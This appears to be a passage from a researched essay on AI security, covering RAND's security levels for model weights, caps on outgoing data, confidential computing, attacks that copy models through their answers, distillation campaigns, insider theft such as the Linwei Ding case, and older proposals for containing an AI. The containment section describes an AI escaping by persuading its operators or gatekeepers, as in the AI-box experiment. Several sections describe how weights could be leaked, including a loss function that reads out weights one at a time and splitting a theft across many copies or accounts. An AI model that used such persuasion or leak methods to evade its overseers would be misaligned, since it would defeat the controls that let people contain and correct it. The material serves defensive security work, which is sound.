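Outside observers have been sceptical from the start. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, has gone through Anthropic's public ledger of findings entry by entry, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his November count. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276. The ledger marked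 217 of those, about 4 percent, as fixed. Anthropic's own figure of 629 patches is almost three times as high, and it is hard to tell from outside why the two differ. Even on the higher figure, most of the reported flaws are still open.

Maintainers disagree about the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, said he had received 45. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor. But pancake (2026) writes in *Myths in R2Land* that none of the 372 reports received about radare2, a tool for analysing programs, were false positives. The two programs may have had different numbers of flaws left. Stenberg and pancake may also have applied different tests, since a reproducible crash is a real bug even if an attacker could not exploit it.

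pancake maintains radare2's million lines of code more or less alone, as a hobby, and the project's own policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Mozilla was in a very different position. Its Firefox 150 browser, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos, which pancake describes as about two months of work by more than 100 developers. Anthropic has also been able to act on what it finds in its own systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues there. That is a company's statement about itself, but it fits the pattern: organisations that control their code and have staff to repair it can keep up, and volunteers mostly can't.

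Anthropic says the bottleneck is now the human capacity to check reports and to write and deploy patches. In October it began to let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which removes the queue at Anthropic but lengthens the one at the projects. AI has made it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, but only defenders have to repair them. So far, the evidence supports the 2015 documents' uncertainty better than their lean towards defenders.

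The dashboard also gives some support to the older remedy, formal proof. It lists about 95 public entries under CVE, the standard catalogue of security flaws, and roughly two thirds are memory errors, such as reading or writing outside a block of memory. They include errors in Linux, in OpenSSL twelve years after Heartbleed, and in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines. The proportion is probably inflated, since Anthropic's scanner runs programs with a tool that detects memory errors. Still, a proof like seL4's rules out these errors in advance, so nobody has to report or patch them. Many of the other entries are errors of logic, such as accepting a forged certificate. Proof can prevent those only if somebody first writes a specification that defines, for example, what a valid certificate is.

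## Keeping model weights from being stolen or copied

Anyone with a valid password and permission to copy the file can take a model's weights, even if the software has no flaws. Developers therefore need defences around the weights themselves. The usual terms for these defences come from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defences. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence (bribes, threats or planted job candidates). Attackers have already used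 the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login |
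| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Caps on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use |
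| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

States can do more than the budgets suggest, because an intelligence agency reuses software flaws and equipment it has already paid for. Another operation therefore costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND put insiders in the third class with criminal groups, although a single employee has far less money, because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

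The claim of protection is weaker at SL5, the highest level, than at the first four. A system at one of those four levels can "likely thwart" all or most of the attackers in question, while at SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that it thwarts most of their operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

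The higher levels also call for more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. If an attacker had a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 9 percent of attempts, four 0.8 percent and eight about 0.007 percent. Real layers are rarely that independent, since the same administrator may run several of them.

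The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Few outsiders see such operations, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

A developer's first step is to find out where its weights are. Researchers tend to copy a model to whatever server they are working on, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. At SL2, staff can still make copies inside the company's network if the security team tracks them and protects them all to the same standard. At SL3, the weights are kept in a small number of central places, for example one each for training, research and serving customers. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including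 a senior executive.

The second step is to let people use the weights without reading them. Customers already do, since they only exchange text with the model, but researchers need more than that. RAND describes three arrangements for them, and a developer can use different ones for different kinds of work:

- Researchers can call a fixed set of functions that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, one function might run the model forwards on an input and another might send corrections back through it.
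- They can run any code they like next to the weights, but only a trickle of data can come out.
- They can work freely in a room with no network connection, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

Checking functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if a program calls it a trillion times. In training, a loss function scores the model's output. A researcher who can supply any loss function could write one that returns the value of the first weight as its "score", then the second, and so on.

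RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run arbitrary code with capped output, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought that weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings is designed for full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rebuild their tools or work in the isolated room.

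### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

Ordinary encryption protects model weights stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and anyone who controls the machine could then read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while the model is running. The chip has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the key exists only inside the protected area. The chip checks each program's digital signature and runs only programs the developer has approved. An approved program decrypts the weights, computes the model's answer and sends out only the answer. The chip can also prove its identity to a remote computer, using a secret the manufacturer built into it, so that the developer does not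 send weights to an impostor.

With confidential computing, an intruder who took over the operating system would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but overwhelmingly recommended it as the next step. In mid-2024, however, it was not ready for everyday use on the graphics processors that run large models.

Two years later it still had gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights on the graphics chip. Chip makers also don't promise to prevent physical attacks, so their guarantees don't cover a thief who has the hardware and a good laboratory.

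Thiergart and colleagues also note that, even with signatures, an attacker might combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. In one research design, the chip verifies the order of the tasks as well as each task. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that no combination of them leaks anything, though this would make the software harder to write.

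### Capping the data that can leave

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that they lack with passwords or designs. If a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time to move it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, 8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

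A developer that caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second has three months to notice the theft instead of 15 minutes. At SL4, the cap has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder could change a limit set in software.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which reduces the terabyte to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of "experts", blocks of weights of which only some are active at a time, and a quarter of the weights, or 125 gigabytes at 4 bits, might be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size in memory, here 100 gigabytes. Its example caps are 5 percent of the file per year at SL4, and 1 percent for researchers who run their own code at SL3.

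| Cap on outgoing data | Full file, 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 500 GB | Useful part, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5 percent of the file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 percent of the file a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

The last column matters most against a patient attacker. According to RAND, the most capable hacking groups usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Such a group could hide a slow leak in normal traffic and easily wait nine days for it to finish, and perhaps even two years.

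The caps also add up across copies. If a company ran 20 identical systems, each with its own 1-megabit limit, an attacker with access to all of them could take a twentieth of the file from each and finish in under five days. The same applies to people, since RAND suggests that an approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, enough for the whole 4-bit copy. The allowance is therefore safe only if an attacker cannot take over many accounts at once or if the models are much larger.

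The caps would also make it hard to run a public service. Five percent of a terabyte per year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second to each user, and a token takes up about four bytes, that cap allows eight simultaneous conversations. A 1-megabit cap would allow about 600. This may be why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A tight cap is workable for a model that a developer uses only for research. For models that serve the public at SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that can answer questions but have no function for releasing the weights. Banks and certificate authorities protect small secret keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device for large models.

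### Protecting the building and the supply chain

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk. At SL3, guards search the premises often for intruders and perhaps monthly for unauthorized devices. RAND mentions one such device, a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines that hold the weights, and staff remove or disable cameras, speakers and wireless parts. At SL5, shielding and deliberate noise must also hide the signals that computers accidentally give off through radio waves, power use and timing. The 2015 research survey had listed nearly the same signals as ways an AI could communicate from inside its box.

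Thieves can also get in through a supplier. Developers buy chips from a handful of companies and build on free software written by thousands of strangers, and a thief who alters either could reach the weights without breaking into the building. At SL3, every supplier with access to sensitive material, including companies that maintain the air conditioning, has to be about as secure as the developer. At SL4, staff must approve each program before it can run on a machine with such access, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the review because it depends on so many other packages. Thiergart and colleagues want chip makers to add protection against tampering from the design stage onwards, because a back door in the chip would defeat all the encryption described above.

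### What Anthropic put in place in 2025

Anthropic bases its defences on what its models can do. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which includes measures to protect the weights and to limit misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, though it had not established that it was.

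Anthropic protects its model weights with more than 100 security controls, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Two people have to authorise access to the weights. Employees' computers run only approved programs, and changes to important systems go through a stricter review than before. Other security-conscious companies do much the same.

Limits on outgoing data were less common. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and described a system that detects and blocks unusually heavy traffic. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the network would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed. The company also found it useful that its engineers had to learn what data was leaving, and why, before they could set any limit.

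Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report that accompanied the release, describes the purpose as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". The standard, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use untargeted, well-known methods. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to the abilities of a capable state.

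That puts the aim of ASL-3 somewhere near RAND's SL3, though ASL-3 aims for less protection against insiders, whom RAND includes among the attackers SL3 should stop. The reasoning about states holds for weapons they can already build, but it doesn't address a state that wants the model for its commercial value or to avoid the cost of training one.

### Known leaks

In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA. The second was a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an early customer's employee had leaked it and that it was a compressed version of an older model.

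In the Mistral leak, as with LLaMA, the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so a cap on outgoing data would not have helped. The leaked Mistral copy was compressed, and people still downloaded and used it, so compressed copies are a practical concern too.

Since then, no frontier developer appears to have announced that an outsider broke in and copied its weights. This is weak evidence of safety, because a company that never detected a theft could not announce it, and several of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

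### Work towards Security Level 5

The most organised attempt to reach SL5 is a task force that began in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data centres and national security. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 participants.

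That month the group issued version 0.1 of its standard. Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029, and want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It lists security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it, and their companies have not necessarily adopted it.

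Thiergart and colleagues propose a private network that has no connection to the internet and may link several sites. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the most valuable models and only the software needed to run them. Hardware limits the data that can leave an enclave. Experiments run outside the enclaves, on the wider private network. To save bandwidth, a model in an enclave might send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

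This design makes it hard for companies to train one model in several data centres at once, because those data centres constantly exchange far more data about how the weights should change than an enclave's limit would allow. Staff would have to carry the data between sites on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training impossible. They also do not know whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a major state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. Nor do they know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

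The approach depends on the model being much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say developers will need other controls if that stops being true, for instance because small models become as capable as today's large ones.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, calls for the American government to play a larger part and proposes a national programme to reach that level. RAND has since extended its method from weights to know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal methods and designs. A bandwidth cap would not slow these thefts, because they don't involve copying a large file.

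### Copying a model through its answers

Some attackers never touch the file. They ask the model questions, as any customer can, and work backwards from the answers.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 how well this works on simple models. A logistic regression takes d numbers about a case, such as a loan application, and returns a probability p. It does so by multiplying each number x_i by a weight w_i, adding up the results with a constant b, and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

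ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d + b

The attacker chose the x values, so the only unknowns are the d weights and b. Each question gives one equation, so d + 1 suitably chosen questions are enough to solve for all the unknowns. For a model with 100 inputs, that is 101 questions. Tramèr's group used this method to copy models on commercial services from Amazon and BigML, and found related methods for decision trees and small neural networks.

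Large language models have too many layers for such a direct solution, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of several commercial models. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. It calculates the list of scores, z, by multiplying a short internal list of h numbers, v, by a large matrix W, so that z = Wv. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand. Because v has only h numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many questions the attacker asks. By collecting more than h lists and counting the independent directions, the attacker learns h, which companies often keep secret. The same calculation gives W, up to a change of coordinates that the attacker cannot determine.

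For two of OpenAI's smaller models, extracting one layer cost less than $20. Carlini's group estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack. A developer can make the attack much harder by returning only text, or by adding a little noise to the scores, as RAND suggests for SL4. Even when the attack fully succeeds, it recovers only one layer out of dozens, so it is no substitute for stealing the weights.

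Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a set of questions. The new model gains skill mainly in the areas those questions cover. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same month Google described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

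These are the companies' own accounts of their competitors, and outsiders cannot check how they identified the culprits. The figures are also a poor measure of how much the copiers gained. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models from scratch on trillions. The Chinese models could have learned particular skills from the answers, such as programming or tool use, but their developers still had to do most of the training themselves. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about 300 million tokens, which is very little unless the company chose the questions with great care.

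The campaigns do show why limiting each customer's use is a poor defence. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. In 2024, RAND had recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across all their users as well as in individual accounts. But a company that wants to sell its model's answers to millions of customers cannot close this route completely.

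### How much weight security is worth

Some people think the risk of stolen weights receives too much attention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimates that the best models with openly published weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a leading model stolen today will soon have a free equivalent. The higher levels of protection are also expensive. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people that can veto product and network decisions. Every restriction on access to the weights also slows research.

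Open release also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' data there. Researchers can examine the weights directly, including for hidden flaws, and small companies do not have to depend on three or four suppliers who can raise prices or withdraw a model. People who value these benefits worry that a culture of guarding weights will spread to models that pose no particular danger. RAND limits its argument for guarding weights to models whose weights are critical to secure, and says that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

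The four-month figure weakens the case for security less than it seems to. It is an average over general ability, and the lag for one dangerous skill could be longer. It also compares public models, whereas an intruder could steal an unreleased one. If open developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, the lag is short partly because protection is weak, so it can't show that protection is pointless.

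A delay of a few months can be useful in itself. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in the first week of Project Glasswing, the organisations repairing their software would have lost their head start over attackers. But most of the flaws that Anthropic reported were still unfixed in November, so four months is far too short to fix them all.

Developers can also use the lag to choose a cap on outgoing data. If a free equivalent will appear in four months, the cap only has to make theft slower than waiting. For the 100 useful gigabytes in the example, the cap would be about 76 kilobits a second across all the copies an attacker might reach. This is six times as high as RAND's 5 percent a year, but it would still allow fewer than 50 simultaneous conversations, so it would suit a research model better than a public one.

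The strongest reason for higher levels of security concerns models that do not exist yet. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo said he worried less about current models than about those of the next few years, which could plausibly matter for national security. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose models do most of its AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to help build the next one, and a four-month lead might then be worth much more than it is today. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, but secure buildings and new chips take years to plan, so a company that waits to find out will not have them in time.

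## Guarding against insiders

However well a developer protects its buildings, networks and chips, it has to let some people in to build and run its models. Any of these insiders may become a threat because they want money, have a grudge, are being threatened or have been tricked. The 2015 research survey raised the concern that the AI itself could trick them.

### Operators in the 2015 survey

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* puts its measures for staff under the heading of psychological containment. It defines escape broadly enough to include an AI that leaves every safeguard in place but gives its users information that, once they act on it, could bring the AI trust, influence or extra copies of itself.

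They looked for ideas in past research on preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and listed four:

- Psychological screening of operators.
- Surveillance of operators. Their example was an option in sshd, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely, to record every keystroke and all output in a place that the user cannot reach.
- False-alarm tests, in which an operator believes that a crisis has begun and others watch what the operator decides under pressure.
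- A rule that certain critical decisions need more than one authorised person. They wanted a two-person login in which both people were "verifiably human".

American nuclear forces already worked similarly. Two missile officers have to turn their launch switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. People who work with the weapons also go through continual screening, and commanders can remove them over drinking, debt or mental health problems.

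The contributors also wanted researchers to repeat the "AI-box experiment", a role-play in which one player pretends to be an AI in a box and the other is its gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first ran it in 2002. The players type messages to each other for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to open the box. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers who stood to lose money by giving in, and that others replicated the result.

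Yudkowsky says he won his first two games and then one of three more for higher stakes. He has kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't check which arguments worked. The games show that some people who expect to hold firm will give in to a clever human. We can't infer from them how often a real operator would give in, because a gatekeeper in a game risks only a modest sum and some embarrassment.

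Babcock and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI, and that beyond a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. They discuss a proposal to let the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, and accept that this would make it far less useful. Developers have since built their businesses on AIs that hold two-way conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

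The survey's four measures have lasted better than the ban on conversation. Companies screen staff, record what they do on sensitive machines and require a second person for critical steps. False-alarm tests now take a milder form, in which security teams send fake phishing emails to their colleagues. But companies now use these measures mainly because an employee might help a rival or a foreign government.

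### How the controls work

Under least privilege, each employee gets only the access that their current work requires and loses it when the work ends. This limits the damage from misuse of any one account, whatever the reason for the misuse. It does not protect a secret from someone whose job requires access to it.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone. One engineer might write a change to the program that guards the weights, a second review it and a third install it. Two-person authorisation applies the same idea to a single action. Anthropic and RAND, for example, both treat copying the weights as needing more than one person's approval. The system has to tie each approval to the exact command, or an employee could get approval for a harmless job and then run a different one.

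Suppose 100 employees can approve such requests, and two of them secretly work for a competitor. If one of them asks for a copy and the system picks an approver at random from the other 99 employees, the chance of drawing the accomplice is about 1 percent. If employees can choose their own approvers, the two can approve each other's requests once they find each other.

Honest approvers who don't read what they approve are probably a bigger problem. If they approve a fifth of requests without reading them, a thief who makes five requests has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, chance that at least one is approved unread. A company can reduce this risk by investigating suspicious refusals, so that the thief can't just try again. It can also require approval for fewer actions. A missile crew would never mistake a launch for routine work, but engineers copy files and change code all day, and if every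 copy needed a second signature, people would soon sign without reading.

Logging helps only if the people under observation cannot edit the log. The usual method is to send each entry at once to a separate machine that they cannot write to. Engineers can also chain the entries together with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. For each new entry e_i, the system computes

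h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so altering entry 50 changes fingerprint 50 and all the later ones. A copy of the latest fingerprint, stored elsewhere, then exposes the change. Babcock and colleagues similarly require that an AI in a container have no direct control over the logs of its own operation.

Vetting is difficult because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and a screening process catches 80 percent of spies but also flags 5 percent of honest people. It would miss one spy and flag the other four, along with about 250 honest employees. The company would then have to investigate everyone flagged.

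The controls work differently against a thief, a coerced employee and a deceived one.

| Control | Thief | Coerced employee | Deceived employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the thief can take | Makes most employees less worth threatening | Limits what the deceiver gains |
| Separation of duties and two-person authorisation | Forces the thief to find an accomplice or fool a colleague | Lets the employee truthfully say, "I can't do this alone" | Gives a second person the chance to spot the trick |
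| Protected logs | Deter theft and help to prove it | Deter little if the employee fears the blackmailer more | Deter nothing, but help to trace the damage |
| Vetting | May reveal past dishonesty or a second employer | May reveal debts or other pressure points | Does almost nothing, since the person is honest |
| Training and drills | Do almost nothing | Can teach staff how to report a threat | Can teach staff to recognise common tricks |

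A coerced employee also needs to be able to report the threat without losing their job over whatever the blackmailer knows. Otherwise, strict vetting can make blackmail easier, because it gives staff more to hide. Deception is the case closest to the 2015 worry. A second person helps against it only if the story that fooled the first doesn't also fool them. Now that AI agents have the kind of access staff have, a company also has to make sure the second person is human, as the survey foresaw.

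### Linwei Ding at Google

Google had many of these controls when one of its engineers stole its secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes them. Google logged file transfers, restricted the most sensitive material to staff whose jobs related to it, and limited network access for employees visiting China. Its software also compared badge scans with login locations and sent an alert if, for example, someone seemed to enter an office in one place while logging in from another.

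Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. He needed the confidential material for his job, so least privilege did not keep it from him. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied the text into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month, the head of a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

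Google noticed a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only after this, and found the earlier uploads more than 19 months after the first one.

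The logs therefore provided evidence afterwards but did not alert Google at the time. Google also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his request on three days in December, making it look as if Ding was in the office when he was in China. This favour made the badge records false, whatever the colleague knew.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential* reports that on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The indictment had alleged that he took more than 1,000 files. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*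 (2026), his lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not establish this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. The problem seems to have been timing, because the documents in the indictment that link Zhisuan to Chinese state policy date from November and December 2023, months after most of the copying.

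Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum for each theft count was ten years, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was only zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for a systematic and brazen theft. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, which is hard to establish for documents that may never have been used.

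Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

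An earlier Google case ended in a similar sentence. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret* also records a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, about five months after the sentence. Criminal penalties and financial awards can't remove the knowledge a competitor has gained from a stolen design.

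### xAI's lawsuits

Engineers in California can move between competitors easily because state law voids most non-compete agreements, but their former employers can still sue over secrets they take with them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued one of its former engineers, and a month later it sued OpenAI. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* summarises the claim that eight employees had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI.

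The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the second suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts about OpenAI's conduct. xAI had not described how OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or how they used anything stolen once they worked there. She let xAI try again, but in June she found that its amended complaint still failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that this dismissal was final, so xAI cannot file the suit again.

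Neither ruling settles whether the engineers took anything, but they show how little a company can recover from a competitor in court if it knows only what its own staff did. xAI could search its own logs for downloads, but any evidence of what happened next would be inside OpenAI. A developer that relies on lawsuits to protect its methods has to prove what a competitor did, which it usually can't observe.

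### Know-how that fits in one conversation

Ding took documents, which a company can at least log, but an employee's memory is harder to monitor. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights deals with this problem. It defines the insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include model architectures, training recipes, and ways to make a finished model faster or more capable.

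Stealing an AI developer's methods can be worth a great deal. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor with two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as one with the latest. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but stolen methods help with every later model too. The methods are worth less to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply them, although such a thief could sell them to someone who has those resources.

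A useful idea can also be very small. A 500-word explanation is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and takes under four minutes to say aloud. A connection capped at one megabit a second would take 93 days to transmit a terabyte of weights, but only 0.024 seconds to transmit the explanation. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Its example is the attention mechanism, the central part of the transformer design behind today's language models. Participants in RAND's workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

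Many people also need these ideas for their work. A developer can keep its weights in a few places and let staff use them without reading them, but an engineer can't apply a training method without knowing it. The same method may exist as code, in a design document, on a slide and in several people's heads, and each form needs different protection. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a product behaves, so hiding those isn't worth much effort.

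RAND listed 44 ways to steal insights, grouped in nine categories. It also defined five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker it used in its work on weights. Each level assumes that the developer already protects its weights to a suitable standard. Levels 1 and 2 mostly require good ordinary security and need-to-know access. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, and segmented networks. At levels 4 and 5, staff undergo vetting to government standards and work in isolated facilities shielded against stray signals. The company also restricts their remote work, their travel and what they may discuss with outsiders.

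The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole of anything important. When 400 employees know a complete training recipe, a spy can get all of it by recruiting any one of them. If the company splits the recipe into four parts and tells each part to a different 100 people, one recruit can reveal only a quarter of it. A few people still have to put the parts together, and they become the obvious targets.

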